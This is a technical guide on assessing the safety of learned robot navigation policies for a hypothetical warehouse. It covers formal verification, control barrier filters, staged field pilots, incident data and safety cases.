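If d lies between 0 and 1.5, then d − 1 lies between −1 and 0.5, and h lies between 0 and 0.5. So 2h lies between 0 and 1, and v, which is 2h − d, lies between −1.5 and 1. These bounds don't prove the property, because they allow a positive v, which commands forward motion. But v can't reach 1, because h would have to be 0.5 when d is 0, and h is 0.5 only when d is 1.5.

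The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the range at d = 1, where the unit switches on. Below 1 metre, h is 0, so v = −d, which is at most 0. From 1 to 1.5 metres, 2h is at most 1 and d is at least 1, so v is again at most 0, and the property holds.

Alternatively, the verifier can track how h depends on d. Over the whole range, h never exceeds d ÷ 3, so v is at most 2d ÷ 3 − d = −d ÷ 3, which proves the property without splitting. If the tester extends the property to 2.5 metres, the verifier finds a counterexample, since d = 2.5 gives v = 0.5.

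Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with 32 units has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. With good bounds, a verifier can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### 780 navigation policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied this method to the TurtleBot3, a small research robot. Each policy had nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the goal. Two layers of 16 ReLU units connected these inputs to three actions, driving forward, turning left and turning right. The researchers selected 780 policies produced by three reinforcement-learning algorithms, and each policy had a success rate of at least 96% during training.

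They checked six properties. Three required that, with an obstacle straight ahead or slightly to the left or right, the policy must not drive forward on the next step if it could turn instead. The other three ruled out turning on the spot forever, either by alternating left and right or by circling in one direction. A full circle takes 12 turns of 30 degrees, so the verifier had to analyse 12 consecutive runs of the network. The laser beams were also 30 degrees apart, so each turn shifted six of the seven readings by one place, which made the analysis easier.

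Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Amir and colleagues then ran flawed policies on a physical robot and confirmed the bad behaviour. They also tried a faster search that follows the network's gradients towards a violation. It found 1,421 collision violations, compared with the verifier's 2,126, and it can't prove that a property holds.

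A policy with a 96% success rate can still violate a property, because one bad input is enough. The input sets also included combinations of readings that might never occur in a real room. The study therefore shows that nearly all the policies had flaws that their success rates did not reveal, but not how often those flaws would cause a collision.

Checking a single step usually took seconds, checking two steps took minutes and checking 12 steps took hours. Almost a tenth of all checks hit the 12-hour limit, and all of those were 12-step checks. Some policies satisfied a circling property at one point in training but violated it later, so a proof has to be repeated for each new version.

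### What current tools can handle

Verifiers now accept many more kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. It combines splitting with relations like h ≤ d ÷ 3 and runs on graphics processors. The competition's benchmarks include image classifiers far larger than the TurtleBot3 policies.

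A typical property to verify for an image classifier is that its answer stays the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly. This is of limited use for a warehouse camera. The tester can't formally state the property that matters, which is that the classifier recognizes a crouching picker in every image that shows one, because nobody can write down the set of all such images. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of expressible properties as a current challenge, along with scale.

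Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many verification tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple units such as ReLU. The best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, whose verification is at an early stage. A proof is therefore realistic for a laser-based policy with a few small layers, but not for a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters.

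Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally quick way to check a claim that none exists. A proof is also less certain when the network's output comes close to the limit, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds its results. A buyer can ask the supplier to repeat the proof with a second verifier and to prove that the property holds with a small margin to spare.

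### Counting unsafe inputs

A policy fails verification whether one odd input is unsafe or half of them are. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, use a measure that distinguishes these cases:

violation = size of the unsafe part of the input set ÷ size of the whole set

For the tiny network and obstacles within 2.5 metres, the distances from 2 to 2.5 metres are unsafe, so the violation is 20%. Calculating the violation exactly is slow for larger networks, so Marchesini and colleagues estimate it during training. They draw random inputs from the set, count how many lead to the forbidden action, and use the result as a penalty. They then check the trained policies with formal verification.

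The violation gives every input equal weight, so it is not the probability of failure in service. If obstacles in the invented warehouse were between 2 and 2.5 metres away in 1% of these readings, the tiny network would give an unsafe command 1% of the time, not 20%. At a site where 60% of the readings fell in that range, the figure would be 60%.

The mismatch is worse with several laser beams, because neighbouring beams usually hit the same rack or wall and most random combinations of readings never occur. The unsafe inputs may be among the combinations that never occur or among the most common ones. An unsafe command also may not lead to a collision, since the policy may correct it a fraction of a second later. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of a policy on the same input set, but estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often each input occurs and what happens next.

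### Verifying the robot and policy together

Closed-loop verification adds equations for the robot's motion. The verifier starts with a set of positions and speeds, calculates every command the policy could give in that set, and works out the reachable set, which is everywhere the robot could be a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from each new set. If none of the reachable sets touches an obstacle, the robot is safe for the period covered.

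The calculated sets are usually too large, because the verifier has to include every real possibility and can rarely describe the exact shape. The error can then grow at each step. Suppose a robot is 1 to 2 metres from a wall, and each second the policy sets a speed, in metres per second, equal to half the distance in metres. The real distance halves every second, so the robot never hits the wall. A simple verifier that stores distance and speed as separate ranges would also combine the shortest distance with the highest speed:

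| Time | Real range of distances | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 2 m | 1 to 2 m |
| 1 second | 0.5 to 1 m | 0 to 1.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.25 to 0.5 m | −0.75 to 1.5 m |

After two seconds, the calculated range extends 75 centimetres into the wall, so the verifier can no longer prove that the robot is safe. Manganaris and colleagues report that early methods often had this kind of growing error. Later methods track how speed depends on distance, but researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems such as quadcopters and simplified cars.

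The standard test problems show how small these systems are. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 of them, the same 12 as the year before. In one, a network with a single layer of 500 neurons must bring a car to a target area within 10 seconds. The car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, and its initial heading and speed each vary by only 0.01.

If those units are metres, radians and metres per second, a tester would need about 5 billion such starting sets to cover a 10-by-10-metre area with every heading and all speeds up to 2 metres per second. Larger sets would reduce that number but loosen the bounds. The tools are improving, and CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* (2026), solves more of the 2025 problems than the best earlier tools that treat time in discrete steps.

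Camera input makes verification harder because the verifier needs a formula for the image at every position the robot could reach, including the effects of light, clothing and reflections. A tester can substitute a simplified camera model, but the proof then covers only the images that this model can produce.

Proofs that cover long periods are even harder when people are nearby. Someone who walks at up to 1.6 metres per second can be anywhere within 8 metres of their starting point after five seconds. If the verifier allows for every possible movement, it soon can't rule out contact.

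### Checking recorded runs against precise rules

Even when a policy is too large to verify, a tester can write a precise rule and check recorded runs against it. Signal temporal logic is a language for such rules, with terms such as "always" and "within 50 time steps". Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, used it to test a TurtleBot3 policy without access to the network's internals. One of their rules was:

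always: if distance to an obstacle < 0.5 m, then within 50 steps distance ≥ 0.5 m

Each run also gets a score for how far it is from breaking the rule, much like the scores that guide falsification. If the robot stays within 0.3 metres of an obstacle for the whole 50 steps, the run scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Sakano and colleagues checked 100 simulated runs, changed the policy's reward function in response, trained it further and checked it again:

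| Rule | Runs that passed before | Runs that passed after |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn begins, return to gentle turning within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Do not linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

The retrained policy lingered less often, but its worst score on the lingering rule hardly changed, from −0.23 to −0.22. The paper's abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the real robot. That figure matches the 27-point rise in simulation, from 9% to 36%. For the real runs, the paper describes a smoother path but gives no rate.

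This method tests recorded runs against a precise rule, so it proves nothing about unrecorded runs. Even if all 100 runs had passed, they would have supported only a pass rate of at least about 97%, with 95% confidence. Sakano and colleagues say their method doesn't address coverage or rare events. If a supplier describes a policy as "formally verified", the buyer should ask whether the result covers every possible run in a stated set or only the recorded ones.

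Precise rules are still useful in acceptance testing because a program can check months of logs against them. For the invented warehouse, the limit on blocking exits would become the rule "always, if a robot enters a marked exit zone, it leaves within 10 seconds".

### A simple backup controller

A monitor can also check rules while the robot is working and halt the policy when it breaks one. But to prevent a collision, the monitor has to act while the robot can still avoid it.

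One solution is to pair the policy with a backup controller, a simple program that brings the robot to a safe state, usually by braking in a straight line. Before each command takes effect, a supervising program calculates whether the backup could still stop the robot in time afterwards. If not, the backup takes over.

The proof then has to cover only the braking program and the switching rule. If the robot starts where the braking program can stop it, and the supervisor allows only commands that keep this true, the robot can always brake in time, however badly the policy behaves. A certified protective stop relies on a similar idea, but uses a fixed field around the robot instead of a calculation for each command.

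### Deriving a barrier condition

Switching to a backup controller can make the robot brake abruptly. A control barrier function instead limits the policy's command only as much as safety requires.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, it can brake at a rate a, and it should stop at least a margin m from the wall. The distance it has to spare is:

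h = d − m − v² ÷ (2a)

The robot can stop in time as long as h is zero or more. The policy commands an acceleration u, which is negative when the robot brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance changes at the rate v × u ÷ a, so:

rate of change of h = −v − v × u ÷ a

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

−v − v × u ÷ a ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. The less distance it has to spare, the more slowly h may fall, so h can approach zero but never drop below it. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration allowed while the robot is moving:

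u ≤ a × (γh ÷ v − 1)

A filter between the policy and the motors lets through any command below this limit and replaces a higher one with the limit. When h reaches zero, the limit is −a, which is full braking. The robot can brake this hard by assumption, so a safe command always exists.

For a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with a = 1.5 metres per second squared, m = 0.2 metres and γ = 2 per second, the limits are:

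| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m | 2.47 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 2.53 m | 1.00 m | 0 |
| 2.00 m | 0.47 m | −0.8 m/s² |
| 1.53 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² |

If the policy keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter doesn't change the command until the robot is about 2.5 metres from the wall, then brakes harder as the robot gets closer. Unlike a proof based on a chain of reachable sets, this one has no time limit, because a robot that meets the condition at every moment stays safe indefinitely. A real filter also needs extra distance to allow for reaction time and the gaps between its calculations.

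### Barrier functions around people

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) derives a barrier function from the standard's rules for slowing an arm as a person approaches. The function predicts the shortest distance between the person and the arm during an emergency stop and requires it to be at least 0.25 metres. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared.

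The conventional method used for comparison assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. An arm approaching at 1 metre per second takes 0.55 seconds to stop, during which the arm covers 0.35 metres and the person 0.88. To keep the 0.25-metre minimum distance, the arm has to start braking when the person is 1.48 metres away. The new barrier function uses the person's measured speed and acceleration instead, so the arm can keep moving near someone who is standing still or walking away.

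In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm completed 41 laps of its task with the conventional method. With the barrier function alone, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points on its path, because it swerved to avoid people. A version that also limited swerving completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

Parma and colleagues conclude that the last version mathematically guarantees safety. In a test on a real arm, however, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum, including while the arm was still moving towards the person. They explain that people moved too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. The guarantee depends on assumptions about human movement and the arm's limits, which did not always hold in the test. If the controller finds no safe command, it brakes as hard as it can, but if the calculation takes longer than 2 milliseconds, it reuses the previous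 command. The calculation took too long in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour.

Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, tested barrier functions on mobile robots in a mock warehouse. They trained the functions on about 10 minutes of driving per type of robot and 30 minutes of walking by two people. In 10 runs of each of 27 settings, the robots reached their goals without a collision and stayed at least 0.7 metres from obstacles.

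If those 270 runs were independent, they support a collision rate below about 1.1% per run, which is far from the rate the invented warehouse needs. The robots also got everyone's position from fixed motion-capture cameras, so the experiment did not test onboard sensing. The barrier functions were trained networks, so they may not satisfy the barrier condition everywhere. Manganaris and colleagues describe this weakness of learned barrier functions and methods that use a solver to check them.

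### Testing the assumptions

A proof about a filter applies only if its assumptions about the robot and the site are true, and the tester can check each assumption physically.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors measure the distance to every relevant obstacle, within a stated error | The filter ignores an obstacle or reacts too late | Place test objects and dummies at the edges of the sensors' range and compare the readings with measurements from fixed cameras |
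| The robot can always brake at the assumed rate | The robot needs more distance than the filter allows for, as on the damp floor in the earlier braking example | Run the braking tests on the dampest permitted floor |
| The delay before braking never exceeds the stated limit | An extra 0.16 seconds at 2 m/s adds 0.32 m | Time the response while all 50 robots are running |
| Nobody moves faster than the assumed speed | Someone running at 3 m/s covers 4.59 m during a 1.53-second stop, instead of 2.45 m at 1.6 m/s | Measure speeds in recordings from the site, including shift changes |

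The delay needs testing with the whole fleet because it can grow even when nothing is faulty, as it did in Negri's scenario with 50 robots. The assumption about sensing is the hardest to confirm because a sensor may have blind spots that the test objects don't reveal.

These tests only sample the conditions on site, so the tester should give the filter more cautious values than the measurements suggest. If the lowest deceleration in 30 braking runs is 1.1 metres per second squared, a setting of 1.0 leaves some room for a worse floor or more worn tyres. The robot can also check the filter's assumptions in service, for example by comparing its actual deceleration with the assumed rate each time it brakes and lowering its speed limit if the brakes have weakened.

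### Proving the filter instead of the policy

Proving that the filter prevents collisions is usually more practical than proving that the policy avoids them. The filter can be a few lines of conventional software, even when the policy is a network too large for any verifier to handle. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the proof, as long as the filter and its assumptions stay the same. However, if the risk assessment relies on the filter, the filter is itself a safety function.

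The proof also covers only the hazards in the formula, so it does not cover hazards such as badly placed cartons. A filter cannot prevent all contact with people, because someone can walk into a robot that has already stopped. A braking filter can guarantee at most that the robot will be stationary before contact, provided that the person is visible early enough and moves no faster than assumed.

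The policy still affects how often the assumptions fail, so the tester needs to test the filter with the actual policy, as with a protective stop.

The main drawback is that robots may slow down too much or stop altogether. In Farrell and colleagues' pick-and-place trials, four robots travelled about 9% farther and slightly more slowly with two pedestrians present than with none. That effect was modest, but in Parma and colleagues' simulation, the conventional method completed about 5% as many laps as their preferred version.

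Verifying the policy itself can also favour excessive caution. Two policies passed all six of Amir and colleagues' checks, but one would drive forward only if an obstacle was twice as far away as the other required.

In the invented warehouse, two robots could meet in a narrow aisle and both stop because each robot's filter treats the other robot as an obstacle. If this or a similar blockage happened in one of every 1,000 encounters with people, there would be 2,400 blockages a year. If each took three minutes to clear, workers would spend 120 hours a year freeing robots. They might also start to override the filter, which would remove the protection.

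The fleet software can prevent some blockages by giving one robot priority before both enter an aisle. Smaller margins can prevent others, but the tester should allow them only if measurements of braking, delay and sensing support them. The acceptance report should count filter interventions separately from protective stops and deadlocks.

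## Field pilots, the decision to accept, and retesting after changes

Tests, simulations and proofs depend on assumptions about the site, such as how often people kneel in the aisles or how damp the floor gets. In a field pilot, the buyer checks these assumptions by running the policy in the building where the robot will work, and removes protections one at a time as the evidence grows.

A pilot can't show directly that injuries are rare enough. In the pilot below, the policy drives for 14,000 robot-hours before normal service. Even with no injuries in that time, the 95% upper bound would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ injuring contacts per robot-hour, roughly 500 times the invented warehouse's target. The pilot is still worthwhile because demands on the protective stop happen often enough to be counted, and real work exposes hazards missing from the hazard list.

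### Four stages

The numbers in this plan are invented, apart from the limit of 0.02 demands per robot-hour, which comes from the warehouse's acceptance criteria.

| Stage | Exit criterion | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without control: the policy computes commands while the existing program drives, for 2,000 robot-hours | At most 29 encounters in which the policy's command would have led to a demand | A policy command reaches the motors, or the extra computing delays the existing program |
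| Supervised: five robots for a month, 2,000 robot-hours, with people ready to stop them | At most 29 demands and interventions together | Contact with a person, a failed protective stop, or the 52nd demand or intervention |
| Restricted area: ten robots in one zone for three months, 12,000 robot-hours, without supervisors | 95% upper bound below 0.02 demands per robot-hour, and every agreed type of encounter observed or staged | Contact with a person, a failed protective stop, or a robot outside its zone |
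| Normal service: all 50 robots | Extra monitoring ends after three months with demands and encounters in the expected range | Contact with a person, a failed protective stop, or 15 demands in a day |

In the first stage, the policy receives live sensor data, but its commands go only to a log while the existing program drives the robot. This puts nobody at risk, but each disagreement between the two is informative only briefly. If the policy commands a left turn and the program turns right, the sensors then record a path the policy did not choose. The log therefore cannot show whether the policy would slowly drift towards the racks.

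Supervising a pilot also carries risks. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that Transdev, which employs testers who ride in Waymo's driverless taxis, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking, and that one driver could not work for more than 150 days. A supervisor who walks beside a warehouse robot is also at risk, because they spend whole shifts within its reach and hard braking can throw its load at them.

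The stop rules also need to be checked for false alarms, because people will abandon a rule that halts a good fleet every week. At half the permitted rate, 50 robots cause between 6 and 7 demands on an average day. They would reach 15 in a day by chance about once a year, which is tolerable. At twice the permitted rate, the daily average is 26, so the rule would stop the fleet almost immediately.

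Few detailed accounts of field testing have been published. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, follows a ten-month campaign with a mobile disinfection robot from the small company Kelo. Two or three times a week, a developer took the robot into a real building and tried to make it fail, often fixing faults on the spot. Once a feature seemed stable, the team ran endurance tests full-time for a week. This order suits finding faults, but every fix creates a new version, so a buyer shouldn't count the early runs toward the robot-hours that support an acceptance claim.

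### What to log

| Record | How to collect it | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-hours | From each robot's controller, separately for each policy version and area | Charging and parking inflate the total |
| Encounters | From fixed cameras on a sample of days | The robot's own detector omits the people it failed to detect |
| Demands | From the safety controller, not the policy's computer | Stops for loose wrapping and stops for people share one code |
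| Interventions | From stop buttons and remote commands, with a reason | Someone pushes a robot aside by hand and leaves no trace |
| Near misses | From measured speeds and distances | Staff report only the ones that frightened them |
| Conditions | Light, floor, load, rack layout, scanner settings, shift | Nobody records the layout until after it changes |

The log should also keep sensor data from the seconds before and after each event, so reviewers can work out its cause. Encounters with supervisors need a separate label, because supervisors behave differently from pickers and their encounters would otherwise make up most of the count.

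Automatic collection matters because people stop filling in forms. Kelo built a tool to link requirements, faults and test runs, but the team used it only occasionally because manual entry took too long. Ortega and colleagues matched 117 test runs to log files by name, but many log files had no test report. The formal incident reports mostly covered hardware, while software failures appeared mainly in the test reports, so anyone who read only one set would have misjudged the robot. The test conditions were also narrower than a list of test cases might suggest. The person-detection tests that Ortega and colleagues analysed all used one room, natural light and a single person.

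### How a clean record can mislead

Unreported events are the most obvious problem, and two independent records can help estimate how many there are. Suppose workers in the invented warehouse report 40 near misses in a month, a video review of the same month finds 60, and 20 appear in both. The workers reported 20 of the 60 events found on video, so they probably reported about a third of all events. That puts the total at about 40 × 60 ÷ 20 = 120, of which the two records together contain only 80. The estimate is too low if dramatic events are more likely to appear in both records, as they probably are.

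A careful supervisor prevents some failures, which then go uncounted. Suppose the supervised stage ends with 12 demands and 30 interventions. Counting only the demands gives a rate of 0.006 per robot-hour, well within the limit. If every intervention prevented a demand, the rate without a supervisor would be 0.021, which is over the limit. The exit criterion above therefore counts interventions as demands. A supplier who thinks this is too harsh can replay the interventions in a validated simulator to show which ones were unnecessary.

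Workers also learn to avoid robots. If encounters fall from 10 to 6 per robot-hour because pickers take another aisle, demands per robot-hour fall by 40% even though the policy has not improved. Demands per encounter would stay the same, which is a good reason to report both rates. The buyer should check which route the pickers now take, since a detour through the forklift lane may be more dangerous than meeting the robots.

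The robot's settings can change people's behaviour as well. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) varied a robot's shelf height, speed and path during a simulated loading task, and measured outcomes including workers' trust, workload and distance from the robot. Overall, speed and path had the largest effects. Encounters in a pilot run at reduced speed may therefore go differently than they would at full speed.

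A pilot in a quiet area underestimates a policy's demand rate across the site because robots there have fewer encounters and a smaller share of them occur at blind corners. The earlier policy causes 1 demand per 1,000 encounters in open aisles and 11 per 1,000 at blind corners. In a pilot zone with 3 encounters per robot-hour, 2% of them at corners, it causes 0.0036 demands per robot-hour. Across the whole warehouse, with 10 encounters per robot-hour and 10% at corners, it causes 0.02. The restricted zone should therefore include some of the site's worst corners, and the three months should include a busy season.

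### Documented incidents

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company. The state investigators' account, *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), is based on preliminary data. The vehicle had stopped and sounded an alarm, probably because a strip of torn pallet wrapping had entered its detection field. The investigators believe the worker reached under the raised forks to remove the plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him.

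The sensor and the stop both worked as designed. The manual required an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstacle, but the vehicle could restart without one. Other employees told investigators that plastic strips often triggered the alarms. Logging those alarms as successful stops would have turned the events leading up to the death into evidence of safety.

Reports of less severe cases contain much less detail. RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center* has an unofficial copy of a report to OSHA about a worker in Colorado Springs who was hit by a robotic drive unit while walking on the robotics floor in August 2024. He needed surgery for a broken ankle. The report omits why he was there, how fast the robot was moving and whether it detected him.

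Collections of such reports do not provide an injury rate either. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, resulting in 27 injuries, mainly leg and foot fractures. But employers file these reports only for hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses, according to OSHA. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) included minor injuries and found 1,076 claims, 64 of them involving mobile robots. More than half of the claims lacked the detail to show whether the robot was inside a cage. Claims fell by 51% over the period, but the data include no count of robot-hours, so the change in risk per hour can't be calculated.

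Robot injury cases are hard to find because, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, they have no standard code, so researchers search for keywords. The results for "Robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024 and another who died of natural causes. A buyer can use these sources to find hazards to test, but not to estimate how dangerous a learned policy is, because none of them separates learned policies from conventional programs.

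### Do near misses predict injuries?

If they did, a pilot could estimate the injury rate from events that happen every week. The University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), by the Bosch engineer Simon Burton, suggests doing this for automated cars with extreme value theory. The theory uses the pattern of fairly unusual events to estimate how often more extreme ones happen.

Suppose the invented warehouse logs 1,000 passes within 1 metre of a person at more than 0.5 metres per second, 100 within 70 centimetres and 10 within 40 centimetres. Passes become ten times rarer with every 30 centimetres closer. If that pattern continues, we would expect one pass within 10 centimetres and about 0.5 contacts in the same period. This estimate assumes that contacts are extreme cases of close passes, with the same causes. If most contacts involve people the policy never detects, the pattern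 among people it does detect can't be used to estimate how often contacts happen. Burton accepts that such estimates need assumptions that other evidence has to confirm.

Plastic strips had triggered alarms before the 2015 death. Two days before a robot arm fatally crushed a mechanic at a car-engine factory in Michigan in 2025, a worker reported that the robot system had moved while in a test mode, according to court papers described in Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*. The cause of the death is disputed, and the machine's supplier blames the factory's working procedures. These cases show that warnings can precede a death, but not how often, because nobody has counted the similar warnings that led to nothing.

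Injury data from Amazon warehouses are evidence against any fixed ratio between minor and severe harm. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites than at conventional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. If a conventional site had 10 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, a robotic one would have 6 and 177. Applying the conventional ratio to those 177 injuries would predict about 18 severe ones, three times as many as the robotic site would have. The study drew partly on records from 2016 to 2019. Many of the extra injuries were strains from faster work, so the findings are weak evidence about collisions specifically.

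The invented warehouse couldn't test the link between near misses and injuries, because at its target rate it would have one injury in ten years. A supplier with 100 similar sites would have about ten a year and could check whether the sites with more near misses also had more injuries. Until a supplier has done that, a high number of near misses is a good reason to stop a pilot, but a low number is weak evidence that injuries will be rare. Near-miss records can also influence regulation. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), the European Commission considers serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which machines need third-party assessment.

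### Joining the evidence in a safety case

By the end of the pilot, the buyer has certificates, test reports, simulations, proofs and logs, and needs to know what conclusions they support together. A safety case sets this out as a main claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, evidence for each smaller claim, the assumptions behind the evidence, and the remaining doubts.

The University of York's AMLAS method covers the trained model's part of the safety case. The developer starts from the hazards of the whole system, derives safety requirements for the model, and then argues that the data, training, verification and deployment meet them. Under the university's verification guidance, developers should provide evidence about every defined operating scenario. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies to the whole product. It requires a safety case, independent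 assessment, and indicators that show whether the claims remain true in service, but it doesn't require a set number of test hours.

Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, studied a truck that reverses its trailer into a loading dock by itself, an example close to a warehouse setting. They derived measurable indicators from safety goals such as "the vehicle shall not collide", then tested in simulation, with a scale model and with a full-size truck. A reader can trace the links between requirements, tests and results in either direction. They chose indicators that the operator can also measure in service, so that the operator can notice when a claim stops being true.

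For the invented warehouse, the main claim is that the 50 robots cause at most 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ injuring contacts per robot-hour in the agreed operating domain. A short case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy causes fewer than 0.02 demands per robot-hour | Supervised and restricted stages | The rest of the site has a similar mix of encounters | Seasonal staff were absent |
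| The protective stop fails to prevent injury in at most one in 48,000 demands | Certificate for performance level d, braking and detection tests, 10,000 demands on a test rig without a failure | The rig's demands are as difficult as real ones | The rig results alone support only one in 3,300 |
| Robots approach blind corners slowly enough to stop | Trials with dummies, speed logs from the pilot | Racks stay where they are | People may run |
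| Injuries that involve no demand are rare enough to ignore | Hazard analysis, tests for dropped loads | The hazard list is complete | Restarting after an obstruction is missing |

The argument depends mostly on the first two rows. Multiplying the highest demand rate by the highest failure probability consistent with the rig results gives 0.02 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ injuring contacts per robot-hour, about 14 times the target. Design analysis has to justify the remaining 14-fold reduction, for example by showing that duplicated channels and self-checks make failures rarer than 10,000 demands can demonstrate. The certificate is evidence about faults in the stop but not about people outside the scanner's view. A buyer who finds the design analysis unconvincing has to reject the main claim, even though the robots passed every test.

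The last row alone can make the case fail. Suppose loose wrapping stops the robots 2,000 times a year, and in 1% of cases, or 20 times a year, a worker reaches under a raised load without pressing the emergency stop. The target allows 0.1 injuries a year, so even if nothing else hurt anyone, a restart can injure the worker on at most one in 200 of those occasions if the target is to be met. None of the other evidence addresses this risk, because the policy and the stop are both working correctly. The remedy is to make the robot stay stopped until someone presses a reset button from a safe position, and then to test that it does.

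### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The findings of the official British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people in 2006, strongly support this criticism. The aircraft had a safety case, but the inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed serious fire hazards.

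The usual reply is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in acceptance tries to disprove the claims. In the hypothetical warehouse, the buyer could give a challenger access to the raw logs and 200 trials to use as they like. The challenger could pick ten results from the case and try to trace each to a recording, a policy version and a scanner setting. They could also write an opposing case, arguing that the robots will injure someone within a year, and see which parts the supplier can't rebut.

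This only partly answers the objection. A challenger who reads the supplier's documents works from the supplier's list of hazards, and one paid by the supplier may want to be hired again. It is better for the buyer to choose and pay the challenger, and to include warehouse workers, who would probably have mentioned the plastic strips. But Leveson's criticism applies to any assessment where people want a particular answer, including a plain list of passed tests. A safety case at least states its assumptions, so others can challenge them.

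### The decision

The buyer should distinguish an inconclusive pilot from one that shows the policy exceeds the limit. If there are 29 or fewer demands in the 2,000 supervised hours, the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.02 demands per robot-hour. If there are 52 or more, the buyer can conclude with the same confidence that the true rate is above 0.02. Any count from 30 to 51 is inconclusive.

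| Decision | Finding that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every supporting claim has evidence, the limits hold with the agreed confidence, and the challenger found no unanswered gap |
| Accept with limits | The evidence is good for some speeds, areas or groups of people, and something other than the policy can enforce the boundary |
| Extend the pilot | The results are inconclusive, or an agreed condition did not occur |
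| Reject | The results show that a limit is exceeded, the stop fails for a reason the supplier can't fix, or a serious hazard has no remedy |

Suppose the supervised stage ends with 40 events, 22 of them at blind corners. A total of 40 is too many to accept the policy everywhere. The other 18 happened away from blind corners, so the buyer could consider restricting the robots to open aisles. But the buyer would be choosing that restriction after seeing the results, and the longer routes needed to avoid corners would change the traffic. The buyer would therefore need to confirm the restriction with new data from the restricted stage.

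Something outside the policy has to enforce each limit. The safety controller can cap the speed, and the fleet software can close an area if the risk assessment doesn't depend on that closure. A limit on people, such as "trained staff only", needs a door or a gate, because a sign won't stop a delivery driver from taking a short cut. Limits also have side effects. For example, robots at half speed spend twice as long in each aisle.

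Extending a pilot requires either a new plan before the extension starts or a sequential test, so that a poor policy doesn't get extra chances to pass.

### A new policy every month

If the supplier of the invented warehouse updates the policy every month, each version drives for 20,000 robot-hours. With no injuries, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per robot-hour, about 360 times the target. Burton points out that for cars, too, every change to the function or its environment means starting the count again. Pooling the hours from a year of injury-free versions lowers the bound to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 30 times the target and applies to the average of the twelve old versions, not to the thirteenth.

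Much of the other evidence can carry over, depending on what it is about:

| Evidence | After a policy update |
|---|---|
| Braking and scanner tests | Still valid if hardware, settings, loads and top speed are the same |
| Proof of a safety filter | Still valid if the filter and its assumptions are the same |
| How often each type of encounter occurs | Still valid unless the new version changes the routes or how workers behave |
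| How often the stop fails, per demand | Needs checking, because the new version may cause harder demands |
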